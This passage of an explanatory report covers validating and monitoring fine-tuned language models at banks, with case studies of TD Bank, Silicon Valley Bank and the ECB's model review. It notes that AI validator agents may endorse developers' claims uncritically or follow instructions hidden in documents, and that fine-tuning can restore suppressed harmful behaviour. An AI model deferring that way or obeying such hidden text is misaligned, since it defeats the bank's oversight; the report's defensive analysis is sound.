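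Results for the same method also vary from study to study. Another patch, RESTA, raised safety by 5.9 points in Han and Takahashi's comparison with hardly any side effects. In SafeTune's medical case, it raised refusals by 2.5 points on HarmBench but lowered them by 5 points on AdvBench and cut the exam score by about 4. Published results can help a bank choose which repairs to try, but they can't replace tests on its own model.

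### Steering and filtering at run time

The bank can also correct the model while it runs, without changing its weights. It can use a filter or steer the model by adding a direction to its activations. Both methods resemble what bankers call an overlay, a correction that staff apply to a model's output without changing the model.

Simple steering can do more harm than the fault it is meant to fix. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, a basic version raised false refusals by an average of 94 percentage points, so the models refused nearly everything. CAST, which steers only when it detects a certain kind of request, raised them by 62 points. In Han and Takahashi's tests, SafetyLock improved safety by 5.8 points but reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points.

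When SafeTune's developers strongly steered the lending assistant's later layers, where they had located most of the problem, they badly damaged its decisions. A weaker correction in the early layers improved its refusals without reducing the quality of its decisions.

These corrections work only while the software that applies them is in place. If an engineer moves the adapter to a new server and forgets the steering, the original fault returns. The inventory entry should therefore list the correction as part of the model. General-purpose filters also caught few unsafe answers in financial tests.

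### Restricted use and early release

If no repair works well enough, the bank can limit how the model is used. The complaints-desk adapter might draft letters only about card fees, or only for staff who read each letter in full before sending it.

The bank may also want to release a model before the validators have finished. SR 26-2 accepts that this may be necessary, for example to meet an urgent business need. In that case, the agencies suggest paying more attention to the model's limitations, explaining them to the relevant people, and adding controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

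That passage covers incomplete validation, so it is a poor basis for releasing a model that has already failed a safety test. In that case, the validators have done their work and found a fault. A bank should also ask who created the urgency. In January 2012, the investment office needed a new model quickly because it was over its risk limit, and that was a good reason to review the model slowly.

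Limits on a model's use protect against some kinds of harm better than others. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the bankers' formula for expected loss to AI agents, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm can spread. Suppose the complaints desk receives 20,000 letters a month, one in 2,000 of them asks for help with a fraud, and the model complies with 20% of those requests. The bank would expect two harmful answers a month. Restricting the model to a tenth of the letters would reduce that to one every five months, but each harmful answer would be just as serious.

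Nagaraj and Lee also prove that when harm is irreversible, no amount of detection or later correction can make up for missing prevention. The proof assumes that nobody can intercept the action beforehand. An employee who reads each draft can intercept it, so a cautious early release may be reasonable in that case. If the model writes directly to customers, monitoring can detect a harmful answer, such as instructions for forging a payslip, only after the model has sent it.

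The conditions also need to take effect without anyone having to remember them. JPMorgan's model kept running even though the office had not finished the automation that its approval required. If the approval had expired after 30 days unless the validators renewed it, missing the deadline would have switched the model off. SafeTune includes a similar control, which holds back a version until it meets set safety thresholds and lets the firm return to an earlier one.

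### Validating the repaired model

A bank has to treat a repaired model as a new one and test it for more than the fault the repair was meant to fix. After patching and steering, SafeTune's lending assistant refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than it had before fine-tuning. Validators who repeated only that test would have approved the repair.

The fair-lending results were much worse. The repaired assistant still gave reasons based on attributes such as sex or religion in 83.3% of its responses to adversarial prompts. The repair had corrected perhaps three of 24 responses, leaving the rate well above the original 66.7%. No lender should release a model with that result, whatever its general refusal rate.

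Developers should use their practice prompts to choose the strength of a patch. Validators then need to test the patched model on fresh harmful requests, harmless requests, the legal tests and the original task, because the repairs in these studies sometimes improved performance on one of these and worsened it on another.

An adapter that the bank retrains every month may need to pass its tests more than once. Seth and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive further fine-tuning, and they cite work in which light fine-tuning brought back hazardous behavior that unlearning had suppressed. Until there is better evidence, the bank should reapply the repair after each round of training and treat the repaired adapter as untested.

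### AI agents as validators

A bank facing up to 144 full validations a year for the 48 adapters has reason to give some of the work to AI agents. An agent can read the developers' documents, run tests and draft findings in minutes. But a bank that introduces agents usually also organizes its records and automates its routine checks, and it may credit the agents with improvements that came from the automation.

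*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish what an agent adds to validation from what automation achieves without it. The bank first builds a workflow of fixed tests that uses no language model. It then adds one agent task to the same workflow and credits the agent only with faults it finds that the fixed tests did not report. The agent can propose findings but can't approve a model, close an issue or waive a test.

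The study illustrates this with six versions of an invented credit score, which contain five faults in total. Fixed tests find three, including a wrong number in the software that raises a risky applicant's score from 536 to 561, above the 550 needed for a loan. They miss the other two. In one, the developers call the model's predictions acceptable although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected. In the other, the developers leave out the evidence needed to tell whether using a borrower's district disadvantages some groups.

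Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five simple scripts that imitate different kinds of validator. One script only repeats what the fixed tests have reported. On ordinary measures, it finds three of the five faults and judges four of the six versions correctly, but it adds no detections of its own. Three other flawed scripts get the same ordinary scores, so a bank that looked only at accuracy could not tell the four apart. One of these three asks for more evidence every time, which leads to 12 unnecessary requests. Another reports harmless differences as defects and raises nine false alarms out of a possible 14. The third endorses whatever the developers state, including all three of their false statements.

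If an agent finds a fault that an ordinary test could have caught, the bank adds that test to the fixed workflow, and the agent gets credit for the discovery only once. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a check on defaults in each group of borrowers, the unchanged script that repeats the test results went from four correct versions to five.

No language model took part in the experiment, so it provides no evidence about whether agents are good validators. It does show how easily an evaluation of them can mislead. Earlier versions of the test package passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects, including wording that hinted at the right answer. The planned pilot will test real agents on 12 families of cases, with two versions of each. Even if the agents make no serious errors in any family, the true error rate could be as high as 22%.

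The study also sets a financial test. If the agent has a fixed cost *C*, the bank uses it for *N* validations, each use costs *c*, and an hour of staff time costs *r*, the agent has to save more than

(*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

hours per validation. With a fixed cost of $100,000, $100 per use and staff at $150 an hour, that is 67 hours for 10 validations and 14 hours for 50. For the 144 validations of the bank's adapters, it would be about five hours. The calculation has to include the time people spend checking the agent's work and correcting its mistakes.

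For a fine-tuned language model, the fair baseline would be the standard comparison of both versions on a fixed set of prompts. A language model usually has to grade the answers, so the baseline can't be entirely free of AI. An agent should still get credit only for regressions that the fixed prompts miss, such as one it finds by adapting its questions until the model explains how to split a deposit.

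An agent has no bonus that depends on the launch, but it can fail as a challenger in other ways. It may accept the developers' account, as the third flawed script did, or follow instructions hidden in the developers' documents. It also has no standing in the bank, so if it finds a serious regression the day before a launch, someone with the authority to stop the release still has to act on the finding.

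## Monitoring a fine-tuned model after release

Ongoing monitoring lets a bank find problems its validators missed. Staff mostly look for change, which suits a credit score because it tends to get worse as borrowers and the economy change. But any damage from fine-tuning happens before release. If the complaints-desk model has lost some of its refusals, it is as unsafe on its first day as a year later, so staff who look only for change will miss the problem.

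### How the usual checks would do

Banks watch a model in use mainly through performance thresholds, drift measures, backtests and records of overrides.

A performance threshold is a limit the bank sets in advance, and staff investigate when a measure crosses it. The complaints desk might grade its letters out of 100, expect an average of 85 and investigate if the average falls below 80. If 50 letters in a million gave harmful help and the graders scored all 50 at zero, the average would fall by about 0.004 points. Graders who look only for courtesy and completeness might even give those letters high marks.

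Drift measures compare the data a model receives now with the data from its development. A common one in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). Staff sort the inputs into groups and calculate

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

where *eᵢ* is the share of inputs in group *i* at development and *aᵢ* is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a result below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. If complaints about card fees rose from 40% to 60% of all letters, the PSI would be 0.16. A safety regression changes the model's answers but not the customers' letters, so it has no effect on the PSI. Even if harmful requests doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of letters, the PSI would be only 0.0007.

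A bank can also look for drift in the answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest repeating their comparison of answer frequencies after release, with earlier results as the reference. If the reference is the fine-tuned model's own answers and these already contain the fault, the distance between the new and reference frequencies will stay close to zero for as long as the fault lasts. But the method works with any reference, so staff can use the base model answers stored by the validators, and a large regression should then appear in the first comparison. The method can still miss rare answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino used 100 runs in their borrower experiment, and an answer with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many runs.

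Backtests can rarely help, because the bank seldom learns what a customer did with a harmful answer. Fraud investigations can be a partial substitute. When investigators confirm that a customer forged a payslip, staff can look up that customer's conversations with the model. The findings would arrive months late and leave out most frauds against other lenders.

Overrides are the most useful of the four, provided that an employee reads every draft. An employee who deletes a paragraph on hiding debts has found the regression, however old it is. But a bank that tracks only the override rate would not notice a few dozen such deletions among a million drafts. Staff should record a reason for each override, and the bank should send even a single override marked "unlawful advice" to the validators. Once the model writes directly to customers, the bank will have no overrides to monitor.

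### Finding rare failures in live conversations

Suppose the model now answers customers directly and has a million conversations a month, and one in 1,000 contains a harmful request. The model then receives 1,000 harmful requests a month. The base model would have complied with 2% of them, and the fine-tuned version complies with 5%, so failures rise from 20 a month to 50.

| | 2% compliance | 5% compliance |
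|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers a month | 20 | 50 |
| Expected number in a random sample of 1,000 conversations | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| True alerts from a detector that catches 90% | 18 | 45 |
| False alerts from the same detector, at 1% | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Failures in a test of 1,000 harmful prompts | about 20 | about 50 |

Reading a random sample is unlikely to find failures this rare unless the sample is very large. A sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 50 failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, staff would have to read about 60,000 conversations, which would take 2,000 hours at two minutes each.

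An automated detector can check every conversation, but its 45 true alerts are mixed in with about 10,000 false ones, so staff would have to read about 220 alerts for each failure they found. Counting alerts wouldn't reveal the regression either, because it adds only 27 alerts a month, while the number of false alerts typically varies by about 100 by chance. A 90% detection rate is also generous. The general-purpose filters that Gehrmann and colleagues tested caught at most 12% of unsafe outputs with default settings, and at that rate the detector would find six of the 50 failures.

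Targeted sampling finds more failures in the same reading time. If 5% of conversations concern subjects such as cash deposits and proof of income, and 80% of the failures occur there, a sample of 1,000 from this group would contain 0.8 failures on average, 16 times as many as a random sample of the same size.

Staff could also run a second detector on the conversations that the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 40 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, which one person could read in a day. But the detectors would probably share some mistakes, since a fraud victim who describes the crime in detail could trigger both. Targeted methods also overstate how common failures are unless staff correct for how they chose the conversations.

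SR 26-2 has no specific advice on rare failures, but the OCC included them in its November framework for examiners. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may also monitor a system in real time and set thresholds based on the possible consequences, how much the system does on its own, how much its behavior normally varies, and how fast it changes. An examiner could therefore ask why a bank tracks the average quality of its letters but doesn't measure harmful answers. The bank would still need a method that works when only 50 conversations in a million go wrong.

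### Replaying the safety test

The bank can send the model harmful requests itself instead of waiting for customers to send them. A stored test of 1,000 harmful prompts contains as many harmful requests as a month of live conversations, and staff don't have to search for them. The test would produce about 20 failures at the base model's rate and 50 at the fine-tuned model's, a difference large enough to detect reliably. It takes hours rather than a month, and no customer receives the answers.

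Staff again need to compare each score with the base model's score or with an absolute limit, because a model that fails 50 prompts every month looks stable when compared only with its own earlier scores.

The weights of a model on the bank's own servers don't change until someone changes them, so regularly replaying the prompts mainly catches unreported changes around the model. An engineer might shorten the system prompt, a filter might stop working when traffic is heavy, or a software update might compress the weights. Staff should send the prompts through the live service, including its filters, as a customer would. At the rate in the example, if they do this weekly and the test detects the change, the model will have given at most about 12 harmful answers before they find out.

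Frequent tests also produce false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three a year, so staff should confirm a small rise on a second set of prompts before suspending the model. They also need to check the judge that grades the answers, because its supplier may update it. Regrading a stored batch of old answers would show whether the judge has changed.

A fixed test gradually goes out of date, because it contains only the tricks that validators knew when they wrote it. Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend using findings from the logs of live conversations, including new kinds of failure, in later rounds of validation. The bank could keep 800 of its prompts unchanged, to compare results over time, and replace the other 200 each quarter with prompts based on real conversations.

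### Events that should trigger a retest

Some changes need a safety test before they reach customers, even if the bank does not consider them material enough for a full validation.

| Event | How it can affect safety | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New base version | Its safety training may differ, and an adapter from the old version may not suit it | Both the new base model and the adapted version |
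| New or retrained adapter | Training may have weakened refusals | Harmful and harmless prompts, compared with the base model |
| Edited system prompt | A deleted instruction may have prevented some harmful answers | The full safety test, even though the weights are the same |
| New, altered or disabled filter | Customers may receive answers that the old filter blocked | The system with the filter on and off |
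| New tool | The model can act as well as write | Simulated accounts and the log of actions |
| New user group | Customers may make different harmful requests | New prompts written for that group |

A new user group is the easiest of these changes to miss. If the bank opens an internal drafting tool to customers, every file can stay the same, so an automatic check for altered files would find nothing. The manager who approves the wider use therefore has to request the test.

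Events outside the bank should also trigger a retest. Researchers may find a backdoor in the model's base or publish a new way to trick the model, and another firm that uses the same base may report an incident. A supplier that runs the filter on its own servers may update it without warning.

### Incident reports and rollback

Customers seldom complain about harmful help they asked for. They are more likely to report wrong advice or an unjustified refusal, both of which fine-tuning can also cause. Reports that the model helped with fraud will more often come from employees, other lenders or the police. The bank needs a simple way to receive these reports and a named person who must respond by a deadline. After confirming one failure, staff should search the logs for similar requests, since the model has probably answered others the same way.

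The bank also needs a plan for rolling back a faulty version quickly. If engineers have kept the adapter separate from the base weights, they can switch it off and return to the base model. This undoes any effect the adapter had on safety, but the base model may need a longer prompt to write acceptable letters. The bank should store and test that prompt in advance. Returning to last month's adapter is safe only if that version passes the same test, because the fault may have been in every version since the first.

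For more consequential or autonomous uses, the OCC suggests in its framework that a bank document and test how it would suspend a system, keep the business running and recover. To test this, staff at the complaints desk could switch off the adapter on a quiet morning and check whether replies still go out. They should also plan how to find and contact customers who received wrong advice.

### TD Bank's monitoring system

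For years, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, used a monitoring system that checked only a small part of its transactions for signs of money laundering. US banks have to look for these signs, and large ones use software with rules, called scenarios, that flag suspicious transactions for analysts to review. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiracy to commit money laundering. It agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS press release *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

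The bank accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true. From at least 2014 to late 2022, the bank added no new scenarios to its automated monitoring system and made no substantive changes to the settings of existing ones. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the system failed to monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion. The press release gives the 92% and the $18.3 trillion but omits the 74%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that 92% of the money went unmonitored. The $18.3 trillion includes low-risk transactions, so it is not an estimate of criminal money. Three money laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank's accounts.

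After about 2011, TD Bank did not monitor domestic ACH payments (electronic transfers such as wages and bills) or most checks. Most of this gap did not develop through drift, so comparing one month's alerts with the next would not have revealed the omission. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the money laundering rules, adds that the bank's own reviews for years wrongly listed ACH payments as covered. Nobody had tested which transactions the system checked. The bank neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond the facts in its guilty plea.

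Staff saw the size of the gap in 2023, when they compared the system with its planned replacement. The replacement would cover far more transactions, and a senior manager wrote, "WOW, there is a significant difference". A bank can find an old fault in the same way by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model.

The bank also had monitoring that could hardly ever raise an alarm. In 2020 it added Zelle, a payment app, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged customers with more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days, but customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. The following year, executives told the OCC that the bank had scenario-based monitoring of Zelle. A bank monitoring a fine-tuned model can guard against this problem by regularly running its detector on invented conversations that contain known harmful answers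 and checking that the alerts arrive.

Another useful test is to examine activity below each scenario's alert threshold to see whether any of it should have been reported. TD Bank had effectively stopped doing this by 2018, although a senior compliance executive told colleagues that year that the bank did it. From 2018 to 2022, the bank tested the thresholds of only one of about 40 scenarios. Staff at the complaints desk could apply the same test by reading some of the conversations that the detector scored just below the alert threshold.

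Better methods alone would not have fixed TD Bank's monitoring. Employees proposed monitoring ACH payments in 2012, 2019 and 2020, but their managers did not act, and senior executives expected budgets to stay flat. According to FinCEN, managers also approved changes to the scenarios for high-risk countries only if the changes would not add false alarms. A complaints desk with 10,000 false alarms a month would face similar pressure to make its detector less sensitive.

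Reports from people worked only when someone followed up on them. In 2021 an employee's referral led an analyst to payments, some made through Zelle, that had possible links to human trafficking. No automated alert had flagged these payments. But internal reports that repeatedly singled out one laundering network's companies went to only one executive. She told investigators she had not read them carefully because she assumed others received them too.

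### The criticism that bank practice assumes stability

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue that model risk management rests on a mostly unstated assumption that a validated model behaves consistently between reviews. They describe an imaginary hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and depends on a supplier's language model. If the supplier upgrades its model, the fund's risks can change without setting off an alert, because no single part of the system has failed.

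Aldridge and Krawciw propose continuous alarms for systems that make decisions for a fund. One alarm tracks the covariance between the costs a strategy faces and its decisions, which gives an upper limit on "regret", roughly the cost of deciding without full information. The fund can calculate this limit from observed costs and decisions. If it can also rerun the decision step, it can measure regret exactly, even without access to the model's weights. Aldridge and Krawciw have demonstrated the alarm only on synthetic data, and it would be hard to apply to a complaints desk, where a letter has no comparable cost.

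Their criticism applies more to how banks work than to the guidance. SR 11-7 already called for ongoing monitoring, and in SR 26-2 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies let its frequency depend on the model and on the availability of new data, so a bank could monitor every hour under either text. Garcia-Lorite and Merino therefore treat continuous validation as an extension of ordinary model risk management. Their method needs only a model's answers, so it also works for a model on a supplier's servers. But a bank that is allowed to monitor continuously won't necessarily do so. TD Bank left its scenarios almost unchanged for eight years while SR 11-7 was in force.

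The assumption of stability is also more reasonable for a fine-tuned open-weight model than for a trading system that learns as it trades. The weights stay fixed until the bank replaces them, so the bank can test each change separately. But the complaints-desk model has been consistently unsafe since release. Aldridge and Krawciw compare a system's live behavior with its behavior at validation, so even a continuous alarm of that kind would miss a fault that was already present at validation.

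## What supervisors find and enforce

A bank's own controls can fail because staff miss a fault or because managers ignore it. Outside examiners can help with both, since they don't work for the managers and can order changes. But they rely on what the bank tells them. TD Bank's executives told the OCC that the bank monitored Zelle payments, although the monitoring scenarios it used could hardly ever trigger an alert. Whether examiners would find a safety regression in the complaints-desk model depends on what they look at and how quickly they act. The best evidence on both comes from ordinary financial models.

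### The European review of internal models

With a supervisor's approval, large banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. For example, €100 million of loans with an average weight of 50% count as €50 million of risk-weighted assets, and an 8% capital requirement means the bank needs €4 million of capital for them. A model that understates the chance of default lowers the risk weight, so the bank is required to have less capital.

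The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, started a review of these models in 2016. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and raised more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them high-severity. In a separate check on governance at 55 banks, few had a comprehensive framework for model risk management. Of the 45 formal findings from that check, 14 concerned independent validation, more than any other subject.

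The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions, and 74% of them limited how a bank could use a model, for instance by adding a margin to its estimates. The ECB expected these limits, together with the model changes it approved, to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. A 12% increase would raise the capital the bank needs in the example above from €4 million to €4.48 million.

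One common fault is in how banks average default rates over several years. In the ECB's hypothetical example, a bank's borrowers increase from 500 to 2,400 over seven years, while the share that defaults each year falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Several banks instead divided total defaults by total borrowers, which in this example gives 2.7% because the years with lower default rates had more borrowers and so counted for more. A bank's own validators might accept that method for years because it looks reasonable, but examiners who visit 65 banks can see that others do it differently.

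The number of findings overstates how many models were wrong, because some findings arose from unclear rules or from differences in how national supervisors had read the same rules. The 12% measures how much more capital the ECB demanded, not how far the models had missed actual losses.

ECB examiners more often told a bank to change its calculation when the rules were specific, and more often told it to document, analyze and justify its approach when it was free to design its own. US banks have almost complete freedom in how they test a fine-tuned model. If American examiners behave the same way, they will probably ask a bank to explain its safety tests better and seldom tell it that a refusal rate is too low.

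### Approved models that understated risk

A bank can still bias its estimates after supervisors approve its model. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, 2021) studied German banks after new rules in 2007 let them calculate capital from their own default estimates. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under approved models and others under models awaiting approval. The bank estimated the chance of default for both groups, but only the estimates from approved models affected its capital.

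This allowed a comparison of two banks that had lent to the same firm in the same year. Both had to estimate the firm's chance of defaulting within a year, which doesn't depend on the terms of either loan. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower at a bank where it affected capital than at one still awaiting approval. If the bank awaiting approval put the chance at 0.40%, the other would typically have put it at about 0.28% to 0.31%. At the typical level of risk, a gap of that size lowered the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

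The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk and were not just unlucky. The understatement was also greatest where a bank had the most to gain, for example when it was short of capital. If the banks had used actual default rates up to 2012 instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

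Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered a borrower's estimated default risk when its loan moved to an approved model. The worst errors were on loans made after the reform. This fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. This can happen without anyone falsifying data, for example if lenders stop recording unfavorable impressions of borrowers that would raise the bank's capital requirement.

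Banks also appear to have understated trading risk when capital was short. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013 to count the days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its own value-at-risk estimate. An accurate model at the 99% level should produce 0.63 such days on average in a quarter of 63 trading days, and the banks averaged 0.54.

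That average understates how often these days occurred during the financial crisis, when the rate rose from 0.09 to 1.52 a quarter. A large fall in a bank's equity capital (one standard deviation) was followed by 1.17 more of them in the next quarter. The comparison accounts for market-wide shocks and differences between banks, so volatile markets alone don't explain the increase.

Under the Basel traffic-light system, a bank leaves the green zone with its fifth excess loss in a year, which brings closer scrutiny and can bring a higher capital requirement. A bank with four therefore has a stronger reason to avoid another than a bank with five, which has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over this threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just under it. Because most excess losses occurred in 2007–2009, this result probably depends heavily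 on the financial crisis. Sizova, who collected a larger data set, also found that banks' model changes seemed only to make them look safer than they were.

A safety score doesn't affect a bank's capital, so a bank has less to gain by inflating it. But if the complaints desk can't release its adapter until it passes, its developers face the same temptation as the banks in these studies, because an inflated score could win approval now and the penalty may never come. An examiner should therefore ask which tests the bank ran, as well as which results it reported.

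### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank changed a model's assumptions after the model showed too much risk, and its supervisors took months to object. The bank had about $212 billion in assets, funded mostly by technology firms' deposits, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed it.

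One of the bank's models measured how a rise in interest rates would affect the economic value of its equity, which is the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. The change is roughly

−(*D*ₐ*A* − *D*ₗ*L*) × Δ*r*

where *A* and *L* are the values of assets and liabilities, Δ*r* is the rise in rates, and each *D* is a duration, roughly the percentage by which a value falls when rates rise by one percentage point. Bonds that pay out over many years have a long duration. Customers can withdraw most deposits at any time, so the bank has to assume a duration for them based on how long it expects the money to stay.

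Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets with a duration of 4, $184 billion of deposits with an assumed duration of 1, and so $16 billion of equity. A one-point rise in rates would cost it (800 − 184) × 0.01 = $6.2 billion, or 39% of its equity. If its limit is 30%, it has to sell bonds or hedge. But if it assumes that deposits have a duration of 2, the loss falls to $4.3 billion, or 27%, and the bank is within its limit without changing its bonds or deposits.

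Silicon Valley Bank did much the same. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure, the bank had breached its long-term rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it assumed a longer duration for its deposits, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, found the change poorly supported, partly because rising rates tend to shorten the duration of deposits. The bank was also removing hedges that would have protected it from rising rates, and it was soon over its limit again.

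The bank did not backtest the model. Its risk managers collaborated with the business instead of challenging it. Its internal auditors had been reporting since December 2020 that the model contained wrong data, but they lacked the standing to get it fixed.

Examiners saw some of these problems and noted the breached limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report from late 2021 that also mentioned them. But examiners told the bank about weaknesses in its rate-risk management only through written advice or spoken remarks, which don't require a bank to act. While the bank was still classed as a regional bank, a single examiner had two to three weeks to review its rate risk and investments, and sometimes also its liquidity and model risk management. In 2022, supervisors postponed a full examination of rate risk to the third quarter of 2023.

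Supervisors issued their first formal finding on the rate model in November 2022, after the bank's interest income had fallen although the model had predicted a rise. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its wider weaknesses, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

### Whether examiners lacked power or attention

Some of the delay came from pressure on examiners. In interviews for the review, Federal Reserve staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence than they used to before criticizing one. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement on the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Between 2016 and 2022 the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

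In the review, the Federal Reserve describes its own failure and partly blames policies from before 2022, when Michael Barr, who presented the review, became vice chair for supervision. It also admits that the effect of those policies on this bank is hard to judge. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), the problem was instead that supervision had come to resemble management consulting. On this view, examiners already had considerable powers and should have used them to address the core financial risks.

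The open findings support that criticism. The bank had 31 when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. About a dozen concerned computer systems, data and security, and only one concerned the interest-rate model. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate Banking Committee that the bank's routine regulatory reports already showed its precarious condition. Nobody needed its internal stress tests, or any other complex model, to see that it was likely insolvent at market prices by early March 2023.

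Both explanations can be right. Examiners looked at too many other things, and when they found the important fault, they were slow to insist on a remedy. More power would have helped with the delay but not with the lack of focus.

An examiner of fine-tuned models could make the same mistake. She could spend three weeks reviewing the complaints desk's inventory, committee minutes and policy on system prompts, and raise a dozen reasonable findings, without learning that the model helps customers forge payslips. She could instead send a few hundred harmful requests to both the base model and the fine-tuned version. Just as the ECB had a common set of inspection methods for its teams, a supervisor could use the same private set of prompts at every bank to see where fine-tuning had reduced refusals the most.

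### Catches that nobody hears about

Bank failures are a biased sample of supervisors' work, so a list of famous ones could make even a good supervisory system look useless. The public learned about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 supervisory findings because the bank collapsed. If an examiner persuades another bank to correct its interest-rate model and the bank survives, the exchange normally stays confidential.

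The European review is less open to this objection, because the ECB chose models for their importance rather than because they had failed. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, with limits where necessary. For loans to households and small businesses, more than 70% of the investigations found no severe fault in how banks calculated yearly default rates and their long-run average.

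The evidence that examination improved the models is weaker. The ECB found that banks' estimates of the share of a loan they would lose in a default varied much less from bank to bank after its measures, especially for unsecured loans. But the ECB simulated the "after" figures by applying its own floors and add-ons to the banks' estimates. Floors raise low estimates toward the rest, so the spread would shrink even if no bank had improved its model. The comparison also doesn't show whether the new estimates were closer to actual losses.

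Better evidence would compare predicted with actual defaults before and after an examination, at banks that examiners visited and at similar banks that they didn't. The German study comes close to this design, and the approved models in it did worse. But approval also gave banks a reason to want low estimates, so the result doesn't mean that examiners' questions made the models worse. The study period also ended before the European review began.

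The available evidence suggests that examiners find many faults that banks' own validators leave in place, and can make banks hold more capital against them. There is no proof that the models then predict better. For fine-tuned models, there is no comparable evidence either way, because no supervisor has published a count of safety regressions found at banks.

### What examiners ask about AI in 2026

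According to PYMNTS, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in June about their AI controls, their protection of client data, and their plans for an AI failure. They wanted to know whether a system could access or infer data beyond its permitted limits, and whether the bank could shut the system down. The stated purpose was to learn how banks use AI, so a poor answer would not necessarily lead to a finding.

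By October, supervisors had shifted their questions toward security. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators were asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, use AI agents for cyber defense, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from serious disruption.

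The question about Chinese technology would apply to many fine-tuned models, since Alibaba's Qwen is the most common starting point for new ones. It could also lead a bank to trace its models' origins properly. But a bank can learn little from a model's country of origin about whether fine-tuning has weakened it. None of the reported questions calls for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base.

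The state regulators' guide and the OCC's framework could change this. If state examiners using the guide Pape described ask for safety test results for both versions of a model, banks will have a reason to produce them. Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow guidance like the OCC's closely, although it isn't binding. An examiner's questions can therefore change what a bank does even when there is no rule to enforce.

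An examiner who finds an untested chatbot still has to decide whether to criticize the bank formally. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants to scrap policies that, according to Law360, raise the threshold for both issuing and escalating criticism. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners hesitated at both steps, which supports her position. A high threshold is a particular problem for safety regressions, which may cause the bank no measurable loss until someone misuses the model.

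The bar also protects banks from examiners who pile up minor findings, which testimony to the House committee suggests they do. A narrower change would address much of that concern. Supervisors could let examiners issue a formal finding whenever a bank can't produce a before-and-after safety test for a customer-facing model. An examiner could confirm that the test is missing in an hour, and the bank could fix the problem in a few days.

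### Firms without examiners

A software company that fine-tunes the same model for a tenant hotline has no examiners. Nobody outside the company can demand its test results in an ordinary year, and no supervisor can make a weak model more expensive to keep. The ECB made weak trading models more expensive by raising each bank's capital multiplier according to the number and severity of its unresolved findings. The average increase at 30 banks was 0.63 on a base of 3, or 21%, so a bank could save money by correcting its model. Firms without examiners need substitutes for both the access and the financial consequences.

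Contracts come closest to providing access. Examiners already ask whether a bank's suppliers, and the suppliers' own subcontractors, meet the same standards as the bank, so a bank has a reason to write those standards into its contracts. A landlord that buys the hotline could ask for similar terms:

- refusal rates for the base model and the fine-tuned version, on prompts that the supplier did not choose
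- the right to run its own tests before signing and after each new version
- notice of any change to the adapter, system prompt or filters
- the right to switch the system off without a penalty if it fails

A large customer can insist on such terms, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard contract, and consumers who use a free chatbot have no bargaining power. The contract also protects only the customer who signs it. If the hotline helps a tenant forge a payslip, the contract does not protect the lender who relies on that payslip.

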